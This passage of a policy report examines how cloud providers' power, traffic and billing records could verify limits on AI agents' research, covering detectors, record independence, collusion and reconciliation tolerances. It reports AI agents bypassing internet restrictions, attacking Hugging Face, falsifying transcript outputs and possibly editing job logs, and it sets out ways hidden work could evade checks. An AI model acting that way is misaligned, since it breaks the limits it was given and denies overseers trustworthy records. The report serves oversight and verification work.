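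Kimpson trained a detector on the supply current during declared work so that it would flag anything else. Over a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends on a clean sample of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of declared work used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one hidden run entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The detector reacted the same way to training that discarded every update, and it alarmed almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

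All of this evidence comes from single accelerators or servers with a few of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test detection across a whole site. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in step. The paper's method follows this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated it, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a day of observation still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also made training need 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the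 same quality.

The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so an electricity log with a reading every few minutes would not work. Other loads with a similar rhythm also trigger false detections. No one has yet tried the method on a real site, so the detection rates are best treated as a sign that the idea is worth testing.

### Why research by AI agents is harder to recognise

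These methods are meant to detect training. A limit on research by AI agents concerns the purpose of the work and who directs it, and neither has a distinctive effect on power use or network traffic.

In the example of the developer with 100,000 chips, suppose the agents used 12 million of their 20 million accelerator-hours to run their own model and 8 million to run experiments. If each experiment used 64 accelerators for ten hours, or 640 accelerator-hours, the agents could run 12,500 experiments in the month, each far smaller than a frontier training run. Much of their other work, such as preparing data, would run on ordinary processors, which an accelerator count leaves out.

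Heim and colleagues proposed keeping classification manageable by looking only at very large jobs. That is sensible for finding a frontier training run, but it would exclude nearly all 12,500 experiments. Lowering the size limit would include them, but also many other jobs. The classifier might correctly label an experiment as training, but developers also train small models for paying customers and to improve safety, and the measurements would not show which purpose a job served.

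The 12 million hours of inference are harder still. A customer's coding assistant and a research agent both produce code, and they may use the same model on the same type of accelerator, which does the same kind of calculation for each. The source of the requests might help tell them apart, since customers' requests generally enter the cluster from the internet and research agents' requests can stay inside. But text takes up little network capacity, so a developer could easily route its agents' requests through an outside address.

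*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar problem in regulation. The training thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 place no obligations on inference, although a developer can make an existing model more capable by letting it reason for longer or running it as an agent. Inference also makes customers harder to check, because providers receive huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs, instead of long training jobs from a few large clients.

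Another approach is to verify the permitted uses of the chips and see how many hours remain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre keep a register of its chips' activities. An inspector would check the entries, for instance by rerunning some of the jobs, until the unverified chip-hours were too few for a violation. Their proposal is aimed at large training runs. For the developer with 72 million accelerator-hours and a limit of 10.8 million, the inspector would have to confirm that at least 61.2 million hours were idle or went to something other than agents' research. The true figure in the example is 52 million, so a careful inspector would find the excess. But 45 million of those hours are customer inference, which is hard to distinguish from agents' work, and the developer's register is the only list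 of what each hour was for.

Limiting the network would not solve this either. Scher and Thiergart favour giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the cluster. The slow connection can carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. The 64-accelerator experiments would fit inside one group, and so would much of the agents' inference.

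### What the records can settle

The table lists five claims a developer might make and shows how far a verifier could check each one using the provider's records, assuming the verifier has those records and they are accurate.

| Developer's claim | Use of the provider's records | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster was idle | Suffice if the machines were off or back with the provider; strong evidence if they were on but idle | Power and traffic stay low, and the provider knows who had the machines |
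| No job used more than N accelerators | Suffice if the developer rented at most N, or if the network kept larger groups apart; otherwise help only alongside the developer's job log | The provider knows which machines could communicate, but one customer's jobs can run side by side |
| Total use stayed under a cap | Suffice if even full use would fall below the cap; otherwise help only alongside developer records | Billing gives a ceiling, while actual use needs measurement |
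| Agents did under X per cent of the research | Help only alongside developer records, and then only a little | The provider can confirm the total hours but not what they were for |
| Humans chose the experiments | No help | An experiment uses the same machines and power whoever chose it |

A developer's claim that its chips are idle is the easiest to check, although a power reading alone leaves some doubt. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 drawing between 63 and 96 watts, with the highest reading just after a heavy job. Even when a developer declares no work, their energy limit leaves about a quarter (0.13 / 0.51) of the chip's 16-bit capacity for hidden operations. That figure assumes 8-bit operations on zeros, which accomplish nothing, so the room for useful work is smaller. The developer could remove most of the doubt by switching the machines off.

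A claim about job size is harder to check. If a developer rents 100,000 accelerators and declares that no job used more than 5,000, the provider can check whether larger groups of machines exchanged a lot of data. Heavy traffic among 20,000 machines would be a reason to ask questions, but separate jobs also share storage and send one another results, so the verifier would need the job log to interpret the traffic. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are getting better at training one model across several separate groups of chips, so even a true statement about job size might not rule out a large run.

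A provider's bill can show compliance with a cap on total use only if the cap is high enough. The developer billed for 72 million accelerator-hours could not have exceeded a cap of 80 million on those machines. With a cap of 60 million, the bill alone could not show whether the developer had complied. To confirm compliance, the verifier would have to establish that at least 12 million hours were idle, and in the example only 7 million were. The verifier would also need the records of every provider the developer uses, and Anthropic alone has large contracts with three.

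The provider's records can do little to verify the share of research done by agents. The developer's log has to show how many hours went to research, and how many of those went to work that agents directed. The provider's totals would expose machines missing from the log, but not hours relabelled from agents' research to customer service. Site power might differ slightly from what the false label implied, but it probably would not, because both kinds of work are inference.

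To check who chose the experiments, a verifier would have to look at how the developer makes decisions. Approval records, the agents' own logs and interviews with staff would help. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, including those about how a company develops its models.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

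Three announcements in 2026 are examples of such claims. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, specifically the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the settings in which a model attempts its tasks). In September, OpenAI said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they use tools (Press Trust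 of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

None of these is a claim that a cluster was idle. A developer that pauses one kind of work on rented machines has a strong financial reason to use them for other work, and the bill would then look the same before and during the pause.

The run that OpenAI put on hold would have been the easiest to check. If OpenAI had reserved particular rented machines for it and left them unused, the provider's power and traffic records could have confirmed that nothing large ran there before 28 August. If other jobs had taken the machines, a verifier would have needed OpenAI's job log and the planned size of the run to know what to look for. Reinforcement learning also includes a lot of inference, because the model has to produce its attempts before the training can score them. The site-level method for detecting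 training has only been tested in simulations of more regular runs, so its success rates may not apply to reinforcement learning.

Provider records could have done little to confirm Anthropic's pause. If the company replaced a risky environment with a safer one, the accelerators would have kept producing attempts and updating a model much as before. OpenAI's September pause covered more activities, so a provider might have recorded a fall in power use or a change in the traffic between machines. But a provider normally can't tell which model its customer is running, or whether that model has access to tools. OpenAI could have kept training its less capable models without breaking the pause, and that training would have looked much the same in the records.

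A useful check would have needed detailed power and traffic records covering each pause and the weeks before it, along with a list from each developer of the jobs it stopped and the machines they ran on. No outsider is publicly known to have used a cloud provider's records to check any of the three pauses. An auditor or government might have done so privately, but the public has only the companies' own accounts.

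## When two parties' records count as independent evidence

Premise 3 is that the provider's records are independent of the developer's. Two accurate records of the same month will agree because they describe the same machines, so independence must depend on how easily a false entry in one gets into the other.

If the developer leaves 20,000 of its 100,000 rented chips out of its log, a provider that counts chips with its own management software will still bill for all 100,000. But if the provider prepares its report for the verifier from a usage file the developer sends each month, the report will omit the same 20,000.

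### Copies and tamper-evident logs

A provider may hold a complete copy of the developer's job log, for instance because the developer backs it up to rented storage. The copy is useful if the developer later deletes or edits the original. But every line in it came from the developer, so finding the same figure in both places is not independent evidence that the figure is correct.

A log is *tamper-evident* if any later change to it leaves a detectable trace. The usual tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, which changes if the data changes. Amazon offers this for CloudTrail, its log of the commands that customers send to its cloud services, by hashing the log files and signing the hashes with its own key. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, describes this as the closest thing to tamper evidence in the agent-monitoring services of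 Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The signed hashes don't cover what an agent asked a model or what the model answered, and none of the three companies signs its records of individual model calls.

A tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were false when they were written. Suppose an engineer at the developer starts a research job and enters "customer service" as its purpose. The system hashes and signs the entry at once, and an auditor who checks the signature a year later finds it valid. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, therefore requires the verifier to check both that the developer could not have tampered with the evidence and that its claims are consistent and accurate. Ansari similarly separates monitoring, which produces a report of what happened, from verification,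 which produces evidence that the report is true.

A log can also identify the right job but overstate how much computing it needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could inflate the computing attributed to a declared job, for instance with duplicate requests or calculations whose results are never used. A developer might log 8 million accelerator-hours for customer service that needs only 5 million, and spend the other 3 million on its agents' research. The log's signature would be valid and the bill would match the log, so comparing totals would not reveal the diversion. The paper's proposed defences include examining the work itself, by looking for duplicate requests and using software to search a job's code for unused calculations.

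### Three tests of independence

A verifier can judge how independent a provider's record is by asking three questions about it.

- **Origin.** Did the information come from the provider's own instruments and staff, or did the developer supply it?
- **Control.** Could the developer change the record afterwards without the provider's help?
- **Interest.** Would the provider benefit from the same false entry as the developer?

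Each test covers a different way a falsehood can enter both records. If the records share an origin, the provider repeats the developer's error without knowing it. If the developer shares control of the provider's record, it can change that record to match its own. If the two parties share an interest, the provider may make the false entry itself. The table applies the tests to four records that a provider might give a verifier.

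| Record | Separate origin? | Separate control? | Separate interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Yes | Yes | Yes when the customer pays by the hour; less so under a fixed fee |
| Power log | Yes, although the developer can change the load | Yes | Mostly |
| Job labels typed in by the customer | No | Only if the provider locks the entry after submission | No, since the provider has no reason to question them |
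| Provider's dashboard fed by the customer's software | No | Only after the data arrive | No, for the same reason |

The billing meter gives the best independent evidence because the provider and the developer normally worry about opposite errors. The provider loses money if the meter counts too few hours, so it has a reason to investigate, and the developer will complain if the meter counts too many. A long-term contract can weaken these incentives. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than its committed minimum. Until its use exceeds that minimum, a miscount would not change what it eventually pays, so neither company has a strong financial reason to look for one.

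*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes an audit to check how much compute cloud providers supply to customers that export rules might restrict. The provider gathers its allocation logs, billing records and usage readings. It estimates each customer's total using Heim and colleagues' compute accounting, then adds up the customer's jobs and checks the sum against the billed accelerator-hours. Because the provider performs every step, the final check compares the provider's records with each other. It would catch a bookkeeping mistake, but a dishonest provider could make both figures agree.

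Compute accounting also shows why a verifier has to apply the origin test to each number in a record. The provider knows from its own systems how many accelerators it supplied and for how long. But if it reads utilisation through software that the customer controls, the utilisation figure comes from the customer, and any compute total calculated from it is only as reliable as that figure.

Power logs come from the provider's or its landlord's meters. The power company's own reading gives the verifier a third source, and the company has little stake in AI research, but the reading covers the whole site and can't be divided among customers. The provider also pays for the electricity, which gives it a reason to keep the site total right. It has less reason to keep the reading for one rack right, which a verifier would need if several customers shared the site.

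Job labels are easier to mistake for independent evidence. When the provider runs a cluster's scheduler, the label is in the provider's database, and the customer may be unable to edit it after submitting the job. The label could therefore pass the control test and carry a valid signature, even though the customer wrote it and the provider has no reason to check whether it is true. If the provider gives a verifier a spreadsheet with columns for accelerators, hours and purpose, the information in the first two comes from the provider and the information in the third comes from the customer.

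The dashboard raises the same problem on a larger scale. *NovaFabric* notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud can display measurements from agents that run elsewhere, which customers' software sends to Azure in a standard format. A developer that altered this software would alter what the dashboard shows. Cloud companies make first-hand records of agents when they run the model themselves, as Amazon does on Bedrock, its service for using AI models, and those records would pass the origin test. But each company's monitoring mainly covers models on its own service, while a frontier developer's research agents may run on the developer's own software on rented machines.

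### How much doubt a clean record removes

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose that, before seeing any provider records, the verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer broke the limit in a given month. The provider's record is *clean* if it contains no unexplained difference from the developer's declaration. Faulty meters and mismatched clocks will cause some differences even when everyone is honest, so suppose the record is clean in 95 per cent of months in which the developer complied.

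Out of 1,000 such months, the developer complied in 800, and 760 of those have a clean record. It broke the limit in the other 200. If the provider's record is clean in 10 per cent of breaches, that makes 20 more clean records. The chance that the developer broke the limit despite a clean record is then:

20 / (20 + 760) ≈ 2.6 per cent

Now suppose that the provider relies on the developer's job labels, so that many false entries pass straight into its own record and 60 per cent of breaches look clean. The calculation becomes:

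120 / (120 + 760) ≈ 13.6 per cent

The absence of a discrepancy removes about 87 per cent of the verifier's original doubt with the more independent record, but less than a third with the dependent one. Dependence reduces the value of an alarm by less. With the more independent record, discrepancies appear in 180 breaches and 40 compliant months, so 82 per cent of alarms are real. With the dependent record, they appear in 80 breaches and 40 compliant months, so 67 per cent are real. A verifier could still act on alarms from a dependent record, but it would learn much less from their absence. That is a serious loss under a pacing agreement, since each company wants reassurance that the others are holding back.

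A record can pass all three tests and still leave the estimated chance of a breach unchanged. Relabelling hours does not alter the bill, so a clean bill is as likely in a month with that kind of breach as in a compliant month, and the chance of a breach stays at 20 per cent. The 10 per cent figure therefore assumes both that the record is independent and that the developer's method of cheating would affect it.

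Several clean months in a row can also create false confidence. If a breach had an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping notice each month, two clean months would cut the chance of a continuing breach to about 0.3 per cent. But a developer that has found a way around the provider's records will probably use it again. If every breach that escaped notice in the first month also escapes in the second, 20 breaches remain among roughly 740 clean cases, and the chance of a continuing breach is still about 2.7 per cent, the same as after one month.

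### Money between providers and developers

The interest test is the hardest for today's frontier developers to pass, because some of their largest providers own part of them. Amazon's accounts list $18 billion invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), although NDTV Profit gives $13 billion. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's stake at roughly 9 per cent. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments that each depend on Anthropic reaching a computing capacity target. Google's parent, Alphabet, may buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

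Anthropic also pays the providers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), an amended share filing raised Anthropic's minimum spending with Google to $121.3 billion, bringing the total for Google, Amazon and Microsoft to at least $276.2 billion. The three companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Microsoft has similar ties to OpenAI, as an investor, a cloud provider and a seller of its models.

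The firms also work closely together on technical matters. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips designed by Amazon and Google, and Amazon has built a campus, Rainier, dedicated to Anthropic's models. Anthropic expects to pay a further $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Through such close work, a provider's engineers are likely to learn how the customer's software behaves, and the customer's engineers are likely to learn what the provider measures. A developer could use that knowledge to avoid the provider's instruments without help from anyone at the provider.

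These ties give a provider reasons both to protect a developer and to expose it. Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so a limit on research would not directly reduce them. But a scandal over a broken limit could reduce Anthropic's revenue, and so its ability to pay, along with the value of Amazon's stake and the fees from reselling Anthropic's models. All three providers also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic describes them in its share filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". A competitor might be glad to report a breach, and might even be too quick to do so. Google also develops frontier models, so any general limit would apply to it too.

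Investment doesn't necessarily give one company control over the other's records. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 per cent, its shares carry no votes, and it has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board. Anthropic has no authority over Amazon's billing system. The financial ties therefore weaken the case for independence much more on the interest test than on the control test.

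In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, two partners at the law firm Morgan Lewis write that US competition regulators want to know, among other things, whether AI partnerships give dominant firms influence over emerging companies without a formal takeover. They expect regulators to look especially closely at exclusive cloud contracts. This is the lawyers' account, not a regulator's finding, and influencing a company's commercial decisions is different from falsifying records. Still, their account suggests that a verifier should read the contracts between a cloud provider and an AI developer before treating their records as independent evidence.

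### Reasons a provider might refuse to cheat

Cloud providers probably have the strongest deterrent against falsifying their billing records. A large provider's bills feed into the revenue it reports to investors, so a false bill could become a false statement in its accounts and expose its executives to legal action. The deterrent is weaker for power and traffic readings, which do not normally appear in financial statements. A government that wanted to rely on those readings could directly penalize providers for falsifying them.

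A provider's reputation with its other customers also discourages it from falsifying records. Thousands of companies rely on its meters for billing and its isolation layer to protect their data. If it falsified records for one customer, the others would have reason to doubt theirs. A neocloud that earns most of its income from a single AI lab has fewer other customers to lose and depends more on keeping that lab.

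Falsifying records is also hard because many people might notice. Removing 20,000 accelerators from a large provider's records would mean changing the allocation system, the billing data and the inventory, and explaining the power use and the spare parts that technicians fitted to the unlisted machines. Staff who noticed might speak up, although confidentiality agreements could discourage them. But omitting information takes fewer people than inventing it. A single manager could shorten how long the provider keeps traffic records, and the change might look like an ordinary cost saving.

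Even a modest chance of collusion makes a clean record weaker evidence. In the earlier example, suppose that the provider helps to hide 10 of the 200 breaches (5 per cent) and that 10 per cent of the other 190 go unnoticed without its help. Then 29 breaches have clean records, and the chance that there is a breach behind a clean record rises from 2.6 to 3.7 per cent. If the provider helped to hide half of the breaches, the chance would be 12.6 per cent, almost as high as when the provider relied on the developer's labels. The method therefore works much better when a provider is occasionally corrupt than when the two firms regularly cooperate to hide breaches.

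### A logging design that expects collusion

*SecLaaS* (Zawoad, Dutta and Hasan, 2013) considers how collusion between a cloud provider and its customer could affect a criminal investigation. In its example, an attacker rents cloud machines and uses them to flood a shopping website with traffic until it fails. An investigator obtains a legal order for the provider's network logs, but the attacker has already made a deal with the provider, which hands over altered logs without the investigator being able to tell. Even an honest provider might have nothing useful to hand over if the logs had disappeared when the attacker shut down the machines.

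Their *threat model*, the list of who might cheat and how, has three parties. The customer can change the provider's logs only by persuading the provider to do it. The provider can remove entries, plant false ones or change their order. The investigator can do the same before presenting the logs to a court, either to protect a guilty customer or to frame an innocent one. Each party may be honest or dishonest, and the design is meant to handle all eight combinations. Including the investigator is also useful for AI agreements, because a rival state's inspectorate might want to invent a violation.

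The system works in the following steps.

1. Software on the provider's host machine records each virtual machine's network connections and stores them elsewhere, so that they survive when the customer shuts the machine down.
2. It encrypts the sensitive fields, such as the destination address and the customer's identity, with a key that only investigating agencies can undo.
3. It calculates a hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. The entries therefore form a chain, and removing or moving one breaks the links after it.
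4. It adds each entry to an *accumulator*, a compact value that lets someone check whether a particular entry was among those added, without revealing the entries.
5. At the end of each day, the provider signs the accumulator and publishes the result as a proof of that day's log. Other providers can keep copies, so that the original survives if at least one of them is honest.

An auditor who later receives the logs checks the signature, looks for each entry in the published proof and recalculates the chain. If the provider or the investigator has removed, added or reordered anything since publication, one of these checks fails. The provider cannot deny signing the proof, because only the provider has the signing key.

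Zawoad and colleagues tested a prototype on one small cloud server, where collecting the network logs slowed other work by 1.6 per cent. They tried two kinds of accumulator. The faster one, unlike the slower one, has a small chance of accepting an entry that was never in the log, though giving it more storage reduces that chance.

The design rests on the large assumption that the provider is honest when it publishes the proof. A provider that had already agreed to help its customer could put a false entry in the log in the morning, and the chain, the accumulator and the signature would all be valid that evening. It could also leave a machine out of the log. Because the proof appears only at the end of the day, the provider also has some hours in which it could decide to alter that day's entries. The protection against all eight combinations therefore applies only to tampering with logs whose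 honest proof is already public.

Even so, daily proofs could make collusion over AI research harder. Suppose the provider and the developer each had to publish a proof of the day's log every evening, before either knew which days a verifier would examine. If the developer learned three weeks later that a day would be inspected, it could not ask the provider to change that day's record. The two firms would have to agree on false entries in advance and keep to the agreement every day, which would give more people more time to discover it. The proofs would not catch a job label that was false when the developer entered it.

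### When one state directs both companies

The discussion so far has assumed that the provider could refuse to cheat. A government with authority over both companies could order both to keep false records, which matters most when the verifier represents a rival state. The provider's meters would still be separate instruments, but the state could direct the staff who run them, and both companies would be serving the same interest.

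The deterrents to private collusion would then be much weaker. The courts that might punish the provider belong to the state that gave the order. Employees who reported it could face prosecution, and the provider's other customers might never find out. A government might feel justified in all of this if it treated automated AI research as a military matter. If the state made the provider's record clean in every breach, while accidental differences still appeared in 5 per cent of compliant months, 200 of the 960 clean records would come from months with a breach. That is 20.8 per cent, slightly more than the 20 per cent the verifier started with, because every breach would produce a clean record but only 95 per cent of compliant months would.

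A verifier in this position has to treat the provider and the developer as a single source. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* addresses such a case, where leading rivals in AI agree on "red lines". Its scheme has one *prover*, whose claims the verifier checks, and is meant to produce evidence that the prover cannot tamper with. The paper also mentions other proposals, such as small additional chips that monitor an accelerator's memory traffic and tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. All of these would require the verifier to trust particular equipment, but not the company that runs the building. The paper does not address how to find undeclared machines. A provider's list of its customers' machines could help if the provider were independent, but a state could order it to leave a whole building off the list.

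Some separation remains if the developer rents from a provider in another country, since the two answer to different governments. The audit in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* could work this way, with a provider under one government's export rules reporting on foreign customers. The provider's government would have its own reasons to protect or accuse the developer, so the provider would not be neutral either. But a false record would require the two governments to cooperate, which would be far less likely if they were rivals.

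### When the developer is honest but its agents are not

The AI agents whose work the log is supposed to record could also make false entries. A developer might report exactly what its job log contains without knowing that an agent with write access had changed it. The provider's records are most independent in this case, because the provider and the developer both want to know what happened, and the agents work inside the developer's layers while the provider's meters are outside them.

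In the example month, 7 million accelerator-hours were idle. Suppose agents had used 2 million of them for experiments and deleted the entries from the job log. The provider's power and traffic records would show busy machines where the log listed idle ones, giving an honest developer good reason to investigate. The provider's records would be less helpful if the agents, or a person, had relabelled the jobs instead of deleting the entries.

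The separation also depends on what the agents can reach. An agent that obtained the developer's administrator password for the cloud could do whatever a customer can, including starting machines and changing the logging settings that customers control. But it would have to break into the provider's own systems to alter the billing meter. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in 2026, so a verifier should not assume that the provider's systems are out of reach.

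The investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, relied on records from several holders. Hugging Face started with its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring flagged the intrusion, its staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, and outside forensic specialists joined the investigation. For a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face matched its platform logs with logs it had recovered while stopping the intrusion, which the agents had left on a machine at a third party's infrastructure provider. As the victim, Hugging Face had no interest in hiding what the agents had done, and OpenAI held neither set of logs.

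The records of what happened inside OpenAI came from OpenAI. OpenAI reconstructed the agents' activity itself and hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate its main findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI supplied their two main sources, a copy of the messages that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined. The investigators could ask for more data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

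The investigators traced a sample of messages back to the transcripts and concluded that their data covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. This is useful evidence of completeness, but both the messages and the transcripts came from one company's systems, which the agents had been working in. Over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but they could not rule out that agents had successfully edited the transcripts or changed the messages.

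Their main sources included no records from a cloud provider. Power or traffic readings might have confirmed when the agents were busy and would have been harder for the agents to change, but they would not have contained the messages.

Wijk and colleagues also had to use an AI model to read most of the material, and that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two involved in the incident. They reported no sign that it lied in its analysis, but said they might not have noticed if it had. A cloud provider would face a similar problem if it let a developer's model manage the meters that a verifier was using to check that developer's agents.

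## Comparing the two sets of records

Under premise 4, a verifier exposes false declarations by comparing the two firms' records for the same period and requiring an explanation for every difference. Accountants call this a *reconciliation*. In this invented example, as before, a developer rents 100,000 accelerators for a 30-day month, or 72.0 million accelerator-hours, and its agents may spend at most 10.8 million of them on research. The provider's *telemetry*, the readings its equipment collects automatically, shows that the accelerators were active for 66.0 million of those hours. The developer accounts for 64.5 million.

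| Record | Million accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Developer: training | 40.0 |
| Developer: serving customers | 14.0 |
| Developer: research by internal agents | 8.0 |
| Developer: other experiments | 2.5 |
| Developer's total | 64.5 |
| Provider: active hours | 66.0 |
| Gap | 1.5 |

The gap is 2.3 per cent of the active hours, equivalent to about 2,080 accelerators running all month. It could come from hidden research or from two honest firms measuring slightly different things.

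### Making the records comparable

The verifier first has to make sure that both records cover the same period. If the provider's month ends at midnight in London and the developer's at midnight in California, each record includes about eight hours that the other leaves out. These hours mostly cancel out, because the cluster is usually busy at both ends of the month. But if half the machines were down during one of those stretches and all were busy during the other, the totals would differ by 400,000 hours.

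Jobs that run past the end of the month can cause larger errors. A training job on 40,000 accelerators that continues for three days into the next month uses 2.9 million accelerator-hours in that month. If the developer's scheduler credits the whole job to the month it started in, the developer's total for that first month will be too high by nearly twice the gap in the example. Nuclear plants have the same problem with material moving between buildings when they take stock. The US regulations in eCFR's *Special Nuclear Material of Moderate Strategic Significance* require plants to have cutoff procedures, so that the records for each period include only that period's transfers.

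The firms also need a common unit. The provider might count an accelerator as active when it draws more power than an idle one, while the developer's scheduler counts it as active from when a job claims it until the job releases it. An accelerator waiting for data could then be idle in the provider's record and busy in the developer's. Some logs count whole servers, so a job that uses five of a server's eight accelerators could be recorded as using either five or eight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests counting active chip-hours by metering each server's electricity supply. It expects that many methods could work, because the unit is coarse and the industry already uses it for billing.

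The provider lists the machines the developer had and the hours when each was active, and the developer's scheduler lists the machines and times of each job. To match machines to jobs, the verifier needs a key that links the two firms' names for each machine, including any replacements for machines that failed. The verifier can then look for hours when a machine was active without a job, or when the scheduler lists a job on an inactive machine.

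This matching matters because errors in opposite directions cancel in the totals. Suppose that 3.0 million active hours have no job, and that the developer has logged 1.5 million hours of jobs on machines that were idle. The totals would still differ by only 1.5 million hours, but 3.0 million hours of work would be missing from the log. A developer could log such false jobs deliberately to make the gap look smaller. US nuclear regulations guard against a similar problem by requiring plants to compare each batch they receive as well as the whole shipment.

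Idle and repair time accounts for the 6.0 million hours between the 72.0 million rented and the 66.0 million active. The provider's maintenance records might show that machines were under repair for 2.0 million of those hours and idle for the other 4.0 million. But repairs can also add activity, since a technician may run test calculations on a machine before returning it to the customer. The verifier should subtract the hours spent on those tests from the active total, because the developer did not run them.

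### Choosing a tolerance

Suppose the verifier has made these corrections and the gap is still 1.5 million hours. The verifier needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference it will accept without an investigation. It would investigate if the tolerance were 1 per cent of active hours (660,000 hours), but would accept the declaration if the tolerance were 3 per cent (1.98 million hours).

A developer that knew the tolerance could hide work inside it. Its agents could run about 1,030 experiments of the size in the earlier example (64 accelerators for ten hours) with 660,000 accelerator-hours, or about 3,090 with 1.98 million. Neither amount is enough for a frontier training run. On H100 accelerators at the 34 per cent utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, 1.98 million hours would provide about 2.4 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations in the old US reporting threshold. A 3 per cent tolerance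 might therefore be acceptable for a rule about large training runs but too loose for one about agents' research, which can consist of many small jobs.

A tighter tolerance also produces more false alarms. The table assumes that an honest developer's monthly gap is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 per cent of active hours. The last column gives the chance of an alarm when the developer hides 1.5 million hours, allowing for ordinary measurement error.

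| Tolerance | Accelerator-hours | Decision on a gap of 1.5 million | Chance of an alarm in an honest month | Chance of an alarm when 1.5 million hours are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.66 million | Investigate | 16% | 90% |
| 2% | 1.32 million | Investigate | 2% | 61% |
| 3% | 1.98 million | Accept | 0.1% | 23% |

At 1 per cent, an honest developer would face about two investigations a year. At 3 per cent it would almost never face one, but the verifier would miss the hidden work in about three months out of four.

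Nuclear regulators have handled similar comparisons since the 1970s. When uranium or plutonium moves from one plant to another, the shipper and the receiver each measure it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Shipping, Receiving, and Internal Transfer of Special Nuclear Material* (2017), the receiver counts the containers, checks their identities and seals, weighs them and compares the results with the shipper's documents. It then measures the nuclear material itself where practicable. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear plants, calls the gap between the amount the shipper stated and the amount the receiver measured a *shipper/receiver difference*. Most such differences come from measurement error.

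US regulations for material of moderate strategic significance require a plant to investigate a difference that exceeds both twice its estimated standard deviation and a fixed quantity, which is 300 grams for uranium-235. Plants therefore do not have to investigate ordinary error or amounts too small to matter. Under a similar rule for accelerators, a standard deviation of 1 per cent would put the statistical threshold at 1.32 million hours. The gap of 1.5 million hours exceeds this, so the verifier would investigate if the gap also exceeded the fixed quantity.

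A rule based on measurement error would give a wider tolerance to a developer with careless logs. The eCFR regulations also limit the error. When a plant takes stock, the standard error of the difference between its books and its physical inventory must stay below 0.125 per cent of the active inventory, and the plant must investigate and report any breach of this limit. A verifier of AI research would need a similar limit on the error in developers' logs.

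The verifier would also need to know how large the error normally is. Based on operating experience, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 per cent at uranium enrichment plants, 1 per cent at plutonium reprocessing plants and 25 per cent at separate waste stores. The 1 per cent standard deviation in the table is invented, and the verifier could replace it only by studying clusters whose operators it had good reason to trust.

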